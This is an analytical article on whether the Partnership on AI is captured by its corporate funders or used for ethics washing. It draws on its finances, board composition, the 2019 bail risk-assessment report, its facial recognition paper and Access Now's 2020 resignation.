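# The Partnership on AI: charges of industry capture and ethics washing, and the replies

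## The Partnership on AI and the charges against it

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups to write voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, and Apple joined soon after. PAI describes itself as a multistakeholder body and says it is not a lobbying organisation.

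PAI's members, which it calls partners, have included the founding companies, human rights groups, university laboratories and firms from outside the technology industry. In one notice, PAI welcomed both Mastercard and Responsible AI UK, a university research programme. Much of what the partners produce is written guidance and research. PAI's white paper *Making AI Inclusive* offers developers four principles for involving outside stakeholders in their work. PAI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* presents a policy report that compares documentation requirements across eight policy frameworks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. A working group, a workshop and a steering committee contributed to the report. PAI also convenes standing groups. It set up an Enterprise AI Steering Committee, with members from companies,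 civil society, academia and philanthropy, to advise organisations that adopt AI.

A company that ignores a PAI recommendation faces no legal penalty. Yu and Larsen (2023), in *Emerging AI Regulatory Ecosystems*, class PAI as "soft law", alongside companies' own principles and internal audits. The membership terms, which De Laat (2021) quotes in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, are also mild. An organisation declares that it will "endeavor" to uphold PAI's tenets and will promote accountability for putting them into practice.

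Critics object that industry controls PAI, that membership makes companies look responsible while requiring little of them, and that the participation of nonprofits and universities improves the companies' reputations.

### Capture, washing and legitimation

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which industries come to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee them. It cites the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. Capture is more likely when technology moves fast, because the companies know far more than the officials do. PAI is not a regulator, so critics who accuse it of industry capture are stretching the term. They mean that a body meant to serve the public has come to serve the industry it deals with, through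 money, seats, control of the agenda or a shared outlook. The term fits a little awkwardly because it suggests a body that was once independent, and technology companies set PAI up. Still, the founders put benefit to "people and society" in its name, and critics can hold it to that.

Ethics washing is the use of ethics principles, boards or memberships to look responsible and fend off regulation without changing conduct. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, likens it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Some definitions depend on motive and others on behaviour. Behaviour is the better guide for outsiders, because they can often find out what a company did after joining an organisation but seldom why it joined.

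Legitimation is the credibility a company gains by belonging to the same organization as respected nonprofits and universities. This can happen even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

Either charge can be true without the other. A captured body may still do useful work. Lawyers for the US tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, but Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) concede in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that the council paid for a considerable amount of good research. An independent body can also serve as cover. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, which concerns corporate funding of ethics in general rather than PAI, Parviainen (2024) describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy reputation from university ethics labs. The scholars may remain autonomous and criticise the companies freely, and their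 autonomy is what makes the association valuable. Proving that PAI's staff and nonprofit partners are fully independent would therefore answer the charge of capture but not the charge of ethics washing.

### Ethics in place of law

Ben Wagner, a technology policy scholar, made an early academic case that ethics was becoming a way to avoid the law. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), he argued that governments that cannot or will not regulate find ethics a convenient "soft" option, and that companies find it convenient for the same reason. One of his examples is a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Another is the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines, which nobody can enforce in court,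 on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission did not instead call for those rights to apply to digital technology.

He did not conclude that ethics work is worthless. A serious ("thick") approach, in his account, meets at least six conditions:

- It involves all relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
- It has a mechanism for independent outside oversight.
- It makes clear how and why decisions came about.
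- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It does not let ethics substitute for fundamental or human rights.
- It explains how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner's cases were DeepMind and the Commission, but the conditions apply easily to PAI. PAI's whole design addresses the demand for participation. The demand for oversight is harder to meet, because the terms of joining only have each partner promise to promote accountability.

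Participation is also weak evidence of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise do. An ethics body can be tested the same way, by asking whether it has ever stopped or changed a project. If nobody's work would suffer from its closure, it is probably symbolic, however sincere its staff. PAI stands outside its partners and cannot veto their products, so its power has to be judged by weaker evidence, namely whether a company adopted a practice that it would have skipped without PAI.

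Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of treating ethics as only a façade, or equating it with the boards and stakeholder groups that companies set up in its name. She sees moral philosophy as a mode of inquiry that can question self-regulation as readily as anything else. Bietti is writing about technology ethics in general. Applied to PAI, her warning means that a guideline is not wrong just because a company uses it for publicity, and someone still has to read it and judge whether its advice is good.

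### Ochigame's three regulatory options

The most direct attack on PAI came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, then a PAI partner. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept, Ochigame (2019) distinguishes three ways the law can treat a technology. It can set no rules, which leaves ethical principles voluntary; moderate rules, which encourage or require technical adjustments without cutting much into profits; or restrictive rules, which curb or ban the technology. Industry tends to accept the first two and oppose the third.

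Talk of ethics helps industry get either of the outcomes it accepts, no law or a mild one. Companies can point to voluntary principles when legislators ask what they are doing, which makes the lack of law look tolerable. Talk of "bias" and "fairness" treats harm as a defect that better data or more testing can fix, which leads naturally to a law requiring tests. Neither the principles nor this language leaves much room for the possibility that a company should not deploy a system at all. Ochigame's main example is facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws requiring technical adjustments such as tests for bias. Some large companies may prefer a mild law to none, since they can pay for compliance teams more easily than small rivals can.

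This holds up well as an account of what companies want. De Laat independently found that about ten AI companies had publicly endorsed government regulation. Most wanted it to focus on high-risk uses, and they saw this as a sensible middle course between laissez-faire and outright bans. This position is very close to Ochigame's moderate option.

One moderate recommendation is weak evidence of capture, because someone with no tie to any company might also decide that a particular tool needs testing rather than a ban. A pattern across products would be stronger evidence. Ochigame suggests where to look for one, noting that PAI issued a statement on risk-assessment software for pretrial detention, which none of its major companies sold, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the market for facial recognition.

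### What academics have found in PAI's texts and role

Much of the academic literature on ethics washing concerns companies or universities and mentions PAI in passing, if at all. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) examines PAI's own words more closely. It applies frame analysis, a method for identifying what a text treats as common sense and what it leaves out, to seven public statements about ethical AI, including PAI's founding texts. The lead author coded the passages by theme, and the other two reviewed the themes and looked for divergences.

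The researchers found that PAI's texts separate "the public" from the scientists, engineers and businesspeople who will survey and educate it. The texts also list experts apart from "other stakeholders", who range from individual users to companies that buy AI. PAI took it as certain that AI would disrupt the labour market, which narrowed the debate to how companies should design and introduce AI. The only firm limit the researchers found was in PAI's tenets, which oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. They also noticed that, across the statements, business decisions never received the scrutiny given to design decisions, and wide consultation provided legitimacy without committing anyone to anything in particular.

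This is good evidence of how PAI framed its task at the start, but it does not show that corporate sponsorship produced the framing. The study also covers the Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International, Access Now and other human rights groups helped draft. On whether to build a system at all, the declaration went only slightly further than the other documents, saying that companies "should consider" not deploying a system whose risks are too high. If rights advocates wrote in much the same way, company money cannot be the whole explanation. The sample also ends in May 2018, so it does not cover PAI's later guidance.

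Abdalla and Abdalla make a harsher comparison, between PAI and the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, the forerunner of the Council for Tobacco Research. Cigarette companies created the committee when evidence of the link between smoking and lung cancer was reaching the public. The industry later used its grants as proof of social responsibility; in a 1990 Mississippi trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported. The parallel is suggestive, but the evidence on PAI itself is thin. It consists mainly of two quotations, one from internal emails that Ochigame had already published and the other from Access Now's statement on leaving PAI. The paper therefore adds an analogy but no new testimony. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives and that no comparable record exists for technology companies, and they do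 not claim to prove intent.

Two broader works describe mechanisms that might apply to PAI. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that technology companies fund and promote their weakest critics, often AI ethics coalitions that discuss governance in the abstract and take the industry's present form for granted. This resembles what Greene and colleagues found in the seven statements, though Whittaker's target is the whole field. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, study influence over governments. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. The count measures how often these patterns appear in coverage of those events, but not how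 often they change laws or what part PAI plays in them.

De Laat studied companies instead of texts, searching the web for what 24 firms reported doing about their AI principles. All 24 built their own AI and had committed themselves to principles, either by publishing some or by joining PAI. Fourteen reported no concrete step in their internal governance. Seven had published nothing on putting principles into practice, and five of those seven (Apple, Samsung, Deutsche Telekom, Sony and Affectiva) were or had been PAI partners. By contrast, Google, Microsoft and IBM had trained staff and released free software for detecting bias and explaining a model's output. De Laat concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not apply to these three, although none of them had an outside ethics advisory group.

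On his list, seven of the 17 firms that were or had been PAI partners had set up a governance body for AI ethics, compared with one of the seven that had never joined (the German software company SAP). The partners were mostly larger firms, so size may explain the gap. For five partners, joining PAI was the only explicit commitment to AI principles on record, and only Facebook among them had created such a body. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and a web search in English finds only what companies choose to publish in English.

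### What each charge predicts

If industry has captured PAI, one would expect a few technology companies to supply much of its money and hold enough board seats to steer it. Broad funding and a board with only a minority of company representatives would be evidence against this. But concentrated funding and board seats would not prove capture, since a donor may have influence and not use it.

If industry has captured PAI, its guidance should also show it. The guidance would be firmest where PAI's corporate partners have little to sell and weakest where they earn the most, and it would recommend technical fixes where a ban or a binding rule was a realistic option. A recommendation that caused a founding company to lose a product or a market would be strong evidence against capture.

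If the charge of ethics washing is correct, companies would advertise their membership and sign up to guidance, then carry on as before. To rebut it, PAI needs cases in which a partner changed a practice because of PAI's guidance. Such cases are hard to establish because a company may adopt a recommendation that it had already planned to follow. Legitimation could occur even if members did change their conduct. Signs of it would include companies citing PAI when they argue against binding rules, and nonprofits concluding that they have lent their names without gaining influence, as Access Now did when it resigned.

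## What its accounts and board lists show about corporate influence

Companies supplied about four-fifths of PAI's revenue in 2024 and just over half in 2025, and their employees have filled roughly half the seats on its board. PAI publishes this information in its annual reports and on Form 990, the yearly return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending and directors. The records are relevant mainly to the charge of capture, since they cover funding and board seats rather than what companies did with PAI's advice.

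### Income and reserves

PAI's founding companies, including Apple, gave it multi-year grants, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. In its first two years it took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax returns that the news organisation ProPublica compiles under the title *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

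| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

Bookkeeping probably explains some of this pattern. US nonprofits generally record an unconditional multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, so a grant booked in 2018 could pay for staff in 2021. But PAI's reserve did shrink, and it came to rely more on new gifts. Its net assets equalled nearly two years of spending at the end of 2018, based on the 2019 rate, and about ten months by the end of 2023. Staff pay was almost two-thirds of its spending in 2024, so losing a large donor would probably have meant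 losing staff.

PAI's annual report, *Principles to Practice* (2024), attributes 80% of that year's revenue to companies, 14% to philanthropy and 6% to other sources. Its Form 990 for the same year, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), lists total revenue of $9.02 million, so companies supplied about $7.2 million and philanthropy about $1.3 million. Rental income of $523,230 probably accounts for most of the rest. Companies supplied about 85% of donations.

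PAI's annual report for 2023, *Meeting the Moment* (2023), breaks down spending but not revenue, so it doesn't show how much companies gave. Donations from all sources came to $5.9 million that year. Even if all of it came from companies, their gifts must have grown by at least $1.3 million in 2024. That is twice the 2024 surplus, so without that increase PAI would have had a sixth deficit.

### The fall in the corporate share

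Partnership on AI (2025) reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It did not explain the change or give a dollar total. The 2025 tax return would show the total, but as of June 2026 ProPublica listed returns only through 2024. PAI did not sign its 2024 return until November 2025.

The percentages alone don't show whether PAI took less money from companies. If revenue stayed at $9.02 million, corporate gifts fell by a third, to about $4.8 million, while philanthropic gifts more than tripled to $4.2 million. If companies gave $7.2 million again, revenue rose to about $13.6 million, with $6.4 million of it from philanthropy. Philanthropic gifts grew a great deal in either case, but one large multi-year grant, booked all at once, could have lowered the corporate share for a single year.

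Foundations have supported PAI for years. An earlier version of its governance page lists Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan as funders, and the MacArthur Foundation gave $800,000 in 2020 for two and a half years. In May 2026 PAI announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose founders include Ford and MacArthur, too late to affect the 2025 figures. The boundary between the two categories is also somewhat unclear. PAI's partners in 2025 included Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the MetLife Foundation, and PAI does not explain in its annual report which category a gift from such a body would fall under.

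### The public support test

US tax law provides another measure of how broad PAI's funding is. A charity of its type normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. The test counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, so that a few rich donors can't make up that third. The limit doesn't apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities.

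PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35,043,668, so the limit was about $701,000 per donor. Someone who gave $3 million over the five years would add $701,000 to public support, and the other $2.3 million would count as excess. PAI received $33,346,641 in contributions, of which $14,988,559 was excess:

(33,346,641 − 14,988,559) ÷ 35,043,668 = 52.39%

PAI passed comfortably. But the $15.0 million includes only the part of the large gifts above the limit, so the large donors gave more than that. A single donor above the limit would have given $15.7 million, or 47% of all contributions, and six would have given $19.2 million, or 58%. Donors above the limit therefore supplied at least 47% of PAI's contributions.

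The public return does not name these donors, and they may not all be companies, so the $15.0 million cannot be assumed to be corporate money. For example, MacArthur's $800,000 would exceed the limit by about $99,000 if PAI counted all of it in these five years.

The test is also a poor guide to capture because it measures the size of each gift but not who gave it. A charity would score 100% if fifty technology companies each supplied 2% of its support, but would fail if its only support were one grant from an independent foundation.

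### The rules on gifts and findings

PAI's main protection against its donors is that it treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support, which is not tied to a particular project. In *Our Funding*, PAI says this ensures its independence in all areas of its work. The rule has some force because a company that dislikes one study cannot cancel that study's grant, and would have to risk its whole relationship with PAI.

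Untied corporate gifts could still give companies influence, because each for-profit partner contributes annually and can stop an untied gift as easily as a tied one. PAI's older *Frequently Asked Questions* called these gifts "membership dues", which is a fairly accurate description. PAI also accepts money for specific projects and works out the outputs and outcomes with the funder. Its funding page does not bar companies from funding projects this way.

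The rule also does not keep a donor out of the work itself. In 2023 PAI published a white paper in collaboration with Apple on whether privacy techniques that companies were adopting could also help make algorithmic decisions fair. Apple's Jerremy Holland became chair of PAI's board that year. PAI does disclose such ties. In a *Funding Disclosure* for one study, it stated that it had paid the full cost itself, that Apple was a donor and that an Apple employee sat on its board when the study came out. Readers can then take the connection into account, but they cannot tell whether or how it affected the study.

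Under another rule, directors approve PAI's overall research and strategic framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects, even where a recommendation would hurt the founding companies' profits. If staff follow this rule, a director from Meta cannot remove a paragraph about Meta. PAI's leaders make the related claim that no company can veto its work.

Ochigame's contrast between pretrial software and facial recognition was about which products PAI chose to address. The board can influence that kind of choice without changing any findings, because it approves the research framework. It also approves every new partner and sets the chief executive's pay.

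In 2025 PAI added the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers and other experts, as an outside check. According to PAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the council is meant to ensure that PAI's work meets high standards of independence and rigour. The council is advisory, so its value will depend on whether PAI listens to its objections.

### Counting the board

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The first board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. Whether the board has kept to the rule since then depends on how one classifies OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and has had a for-profit arm since 2019.

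| Board | Companies other than OpenAI | OpenAI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 annual report | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2024 tax return | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Current website | 7 | 1 | 9 |

"Everyone else" includes universities, foundations, advocacy groups and the BBC, and the 2024 row leaves out PAI's own chief executive. The board split seven to seven in 2023 only if OpenAI counts as a not-for-profit, and nine to nine in 2024 only if it counts as a company. If OpenAI is given the same label in both years, the board met the rule in one year and missed it in the other.

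PAI listed OpenAI among its civil society partners in the 2023 report, but lists it under industry on its website. This may just be loose record-keeping, since Fairly AI also appears under civil society in the report and under industry on the site. Industry is clearly the better label for assessing capture, because OpenAI sells AI models in competition with Google and other PAI partners, and guidance on how to release a model affects its business much as it affects theirs.

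On that reading, company directors outnumbered the others eight to six in 2023, and the next round of appointments ended their majority. Of the six directors PAI appointed in 2024, four came from outside industry, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Ford Foundation, and two came from companies, Microsoft and Capital One. Two founding directors left at the same time, one from Microsoft and one from MacArthur.

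PAI's *Our Team* page currently lists 17 board members. Eight are corporate directors, if OpenAI counts as a company, and nine are not. The eight include Holland, now chair emeritus, and Lama Nachman, who was at Intel in 2023 and now has no employer listed. A ninth corporate director, Roslyn Docktor of IBM, may be missing from the page. PAI announced in August 2025 that she was joining the board, but she appears neither there nor in the 2025 annual report's list of new directors.

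Companies thus have no majority today on any count, which is real evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. But parity also means that everyone else cannot outvote the companies.

The board's top positions have shifted further than the totals. Employees of founding companies chaired the board from the start, first Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and then Holland. In 2026 PAI gave the chair to Jatin Aythora of the BBC and made Prem Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee of the AI Equity Lab vice-chairs. None of the three works for a founding company.

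PAI reported on its Form 990 tax filing that 17 of its 19 voting directors in 2024 were independent. Independence on that form mostly concerns what a director receives from the nonprofit, such as a salary or a contract. An employee of a company that gives PAI money can qualify, so the figure doesn't show how many directors were independent of PAI's corporate funders.

### Speaking for civil society

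PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. PAI wrote in its annual report for that year that she went "to represent civil society". In its 2026 announcement of the Humanity AI grant, PAI also described itself as one of the civil society organisations to receive money in the first round.

The description has some justification. PAI is a charity, and by its own count 74 of its 119 partners in 2023 came from civil society, 26 from academia and only 19 from industry. Many of the smaller groups had no chance of being invited to the summit, and Finlay could at least raise their concerns there.

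Critics who allege capture would answer that the number of partners is a poor measure of corporate influence. The 74 included OpenAI, and the companies, though few, supplied most of the money the following year. At the time of the summit, an Apple employee chaired the board and a Meta employee was one of its two vice-chairs. Governments invite civil society to such meetings partly to hear from people with no product to sell. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI attended in their own right, so PAI's civil society place meant that a body they helped to fund and govern was also represented, possibly at the expense of a group that takes no money from them.

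This objection concerns whom Finlay could claim to represent, so it holds even if she said nothing at the summit that a company would have liked. PAI usually calls itself a community of civil society, industry and academic organisations, and that description would have been more informative to the other delegates.

### From opportunity to influence

The accounts show that PAI has depended heavily on companies, and the board lists show that those companies have had regular opportunities to influence it. Neither can show that a company ever changed a finding. Showing that would require drafts of a guideline from before and after the corporate partners commented, or minutes from the meetings at which directors settled the research plan. Even those could miss self-censorship, where staff avoid a subject unprompted because they know who pays them. The people who worked on the guidance are best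 placed to know whether that happened.

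## What former participants reported and how its leaders replied

Participants from two PAI partners, the MIT Media Lab and the digital rights group Access Now, reported that nonprofits had little influence at PAI. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former Media Lab researcher, published colleagues' emails about a statement that PAI drafted in 2018 on California's bail law. Access Now published its reasons for resigning in 2020. Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, and Rebecca Finlay, who succeeded her in 2021, have defended PAI, mostly in interviews.

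### The California bail statement

In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, explained that every county would have to use a tool to rate each arrested person's risk of missing court or endangering the public before trial as low, medium or high. The state's Judicial Council, which writes rules for the courts, had to address bias in the tools. That November PAI's staff asked academic partners to contribute to a joint statement to the council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation".

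Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected in December. According to emails Ochigame quoted in The Intercept, one colleague thought the draft would "validate" the tools by presenting their faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another called it weak and warned of "legitimation" through industry-led efforts. A third wrote that the names of the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits made PAI look legitimate, although none of them had "any power in PAI". This was too strong, since nonprofits held half the seats on PAI's first board.

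The emails are good evidence of what the researchers thought at the time. But their research had already led them to oppose the tools altogether, and Ochigame had volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition fighting jail expansion. Any list of conditions for using such a tool will look like an endorsement to someone who thinks no such tool can be fair. None of the quoted emails describes a company asking for a change to the draft, so they are better evidence of a policy disagreement than of corporate interference.

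The researchers urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to quit PAI. Ochigame wanted academic and nonprofit partners to leave publicly and form a "counter alliance", and a colleague suggested giving the money that supported PAI to groups doing more on criminal justice. Ito shared some of their frustration, but the lab stayed in PAI. In a private message to David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, he wrote of PAI that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as bail risk scores.

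Ito's remark carries weight because he led a partner organisation and was not writing for publication. But he made it in passing, while answering Siegel's proposal for self-regulation by search and social media companies. In the quoted message, he doesn't identify who at PAI had weakened what. He did not respond to a request for comment on the article.

Several of PAI's partners commented directly to the Judicial Council on its proposed rules for risk assessment tools. Human Rights Watch (2018) had opposed S.B. 10, partly because of the tools, and found "no meaningful safeguards" against their abuse in the proposed rules. EFF asked for meaningful restrictions. Upturn, the AI Now Institute and five other groups asked the council to modify the rules substantially (Upturn, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40*, 2018). PAI membership had evidently not stopped partners from criticizing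 risk assessment, though they differed on how much to demand.

### What the 2019 report asked for

PAI's work on S.B. 10 led to its first research report, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019. Staff wrote it with 30 to 40 partner organisations. The technology news site VentureBeat described the report as calling for the tools to be suspended, while PAI, in its *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), described it as calling for baseline requirements to be met "prior to the continued use" of the tools.

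The report sets out ten minimum requirements. First, the training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. A tool meant to predict crime usually learns from arrests instead, and police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use it at similar rates. Other requirements cover bias, training for users, access for outside researchers and regular audits. In the executive summary, PAI told jurisdictions to address all ten "before further use". It did not believe that any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them, so it was in effect calling on jurisdictions to stop using the tools.

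The report's conclusion is softer. It lets jurisdictions either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until the problems are solved, or try to improve the tools. It doesn't say that courts that choose to improve the tools must stop using them in the meantime. PAI also thought it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group at PAI, recalled that its members could not agree on whether such tools would ever be appropriate, but did agree on the requirements.

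Ochigame's article makes PAI sound more timid than PAI's own press release does. Ochigame quotes a line from the final statement in which many experts suggest that nobody can justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing, and calls it a "meek concession". The same line appears almost word for word in PAI's press release for the report, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), as does the list of technical topics that Ochigame quotes. But Ochigame leaves out the release's recommendation that policymakers either avoid risk-scoring tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to resolve the report's requirements.

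The report also goes well beyond technical fixes. It questions whether a court may detain someone on the basis of data about other people, and it urges legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms whenever they can. If the emails described the draft fairly, PAI's position had become firmer by April. Ito seems to have made his "water down" remark some months earlier, so he could not have been judging the published report.

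Outside groups read the report differently. Logan Koepke of Upturn said in PAI's release that, to his group's knowledge, no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements. Four days later, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that PAI counts among the makers of risk assessment tools, published its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It agreed with the report's principles and kept promoting validated risk assessments as a route to reform. This is roughly what the Media Lab researchers had feared, because a toolmaker could treat the requirements as a plan for improving its product.

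### The comparison with facial recognition

Ochigame thought the concession on bail was easy to make, because PAI's largest companies had business at stake in facial recognition but not in pretrial tools. PAI held workshops on facial recognition starting in September 2019 and published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* in February 2020.

The paper is a clear technical guide. A facial recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a score for how similar they are. Developers or users choose the score above which the system reports a possible match. Raising this threshold makes the system flag fewer of the wrong people but miss more of the right ones. The paper warns that even a perfect score does not mean that two images show the same person, which is useful to anyone questioning a police department's claims. But it puts policy recommendations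 "out of the scope" and ends with questions for officials to ask, several of which address the same issues as the requirements in the bail report.

| Subject | Pretrial risk assessment, 2019 | Facial recognition, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Developers must measure and mitigate it | How do you define, identify and mitigate it? |
| Training | Users must attend training on the tools' limits | How do you train users? |
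| Testing | Jurisdictions must audit the tools after deployment | Which parts do you test, and how often? |
| Alternatives | Legislatures should weigh other reforms where feasible | Could another system or process achieve the same goals? |

The contrast fits the prediction that a captured body would take its firmest positions where its corporate partners have little to sell. Disagreement among the partners can't fully explain it, because they also disagreed about whether courts should ever use risk scores, and PAI still wrote minimum requirements for them.

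PAI's silence on facial recognition may have more innocent explanations. The technology is used to unlock phones as well as to search crowds for suspects, so one set of requirements would have been harder to write, although PAI could have limited itself to police use. In VentureBeat's *Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*, PAI researcher Alice Xiang said PAI started with criminal justice because the decisions affect people's liberty and governments make them. Both are also true of police use of facial recognition, so her reason explains why PAI started with criminal justice better than it explains the silence on facial recognition. Lyons later said that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact and won't always be best placed to take a stand.

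In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft, two of PAI's founders, announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to US police, a restriction PAI had not recommended. Four months later, PAI still had no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Two topics are too few to establish a pattern, but this comparison is the strongest evidence for the charge of capture in PAI's publications from these years.

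### Access Now's resignation

Access Now joined PAI about a year before it resigned. It hoped to help write evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for risks to human rights. Even then, it considered ethical principles only a first step and thought governments would have to add binding safeguards. It was therefore asking for more than PAI's mild membership terms required.

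When PAI released the facial recognition paper, Access Now welcomed it as an important contribution to the debate and repeated its call for red lines, or uses that the law should forbid. PAI printed the comment in *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). Amnesty International added that PAI's meetings had been critical to its analysis of the technology.

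Eight months later, in October 2020, Access Now resigned. In its letter to PAI's leaders, it reported "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also said the partners' views differed so radically that PAI's publications were of little use to Access Now's work. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It recognised that PAI would not adopt those positions.

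The dispute over bans is weak evidence of capture, because a body that seeks agreement between Amazon and Amnesty would struggle to endorse a ban however fairly its staff ran it. The finding about the companies is more serious, because Access Now had joined to influence them and could have noticed a company changing its behaviour even though it favoured bans. The letter is also courteous, and thanks PAI for a good learning experience. But it names no company and gives no example of a request that a company refused, and in a year Access Now can have seen only part of PAI's dealings with its corporate partners.

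Lyons replied in VentureBeat (2020) that PAI was working closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, but that it had been running programmes for only two years and would need more time to "really meaningfully move the needle". She pointed to early signs of progress, including Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to build software that detects deepfakes. She also said that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems, but declined to name the organisations that took part.

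This comes close to conceding Access Now's main point. Joining a research challenge doesn't require a company to change a product, and nobody outside PAI can check an unnamed example. The published remarks also don't address the complaint about civil society's shrinking role. In the same article, Lyons said that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies and had formed no committee on it. A congressional subcommittee had just called four of PAI's founding companies monopolies. PAI did have an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains more widely.

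### Lyons's earlier defence

Lyons had given a fuller defence in August 2019, in the VentureBeat interview that also described the bail report. Asked about ethics washing, she accepted that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry" but replied that its work was enough to answer the charge. She said PAI was trying to push companies to act in ways "they're not naturally inclined toward", and that large-scale change needed the most powerful institutions to take part alongside the least powerful. By her own test, the bail report is a fair answer to the charge, but the facial recognition paper, which came out six months after the interview, is a much weaker one.

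She also said that companies could not veto work that made them look bad, because PAI equalised power among partners in its meetings. That may well be true, but a company can weaken a text without a veto. Staff who want dozens of organisations to accept a document have a reason to soften whatever any of them strongly opposes, or to avoid the problem by making no recommendation. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happened, because PAI seldom discloses which partners contributed to a paper. A rule against corporate vetoes also does not solve the nonprofits' lack of power, a separate problem raised in the Media Lab emails.

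Lyons said that AI research leaders, not the companies' communications departments, had created PAI. Ochigame's article partly supports her. Before a January 2019 meeting with Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was PAI's founding co-chair, Ito told his researchers that Suleyman had meant PAI to be "much more substantive" than whitewashing. According to Ochigame, the two men discussed at the meeting how the promotion of AI ethics had become a whitewashing effort anyway. Suleyman did not respond to a request for comment. If Ochigame's account is right, one of the researchers Lyons had in mind started with good intentions but doubted, within three years, that the wider AI ethics effort was living up to them.

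Her most practical reply was that nonprofits are short of staff and funds, and that PAI had felt from the beginning that it could not expect them to take part without compensation and other support. Such help matters because small charities, unlike companies, can't send a paid specialist to every meeting. But it only addresses attendance, and Access Now complained that it had attended and seen too little change.

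### Finlay and the outside supporters

Finlay took over as acting director in early 2021. In the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* (2021), she listed consensus-building among PAI's successes, four months after Access Now cited a lack of consensus as a reason to leave.

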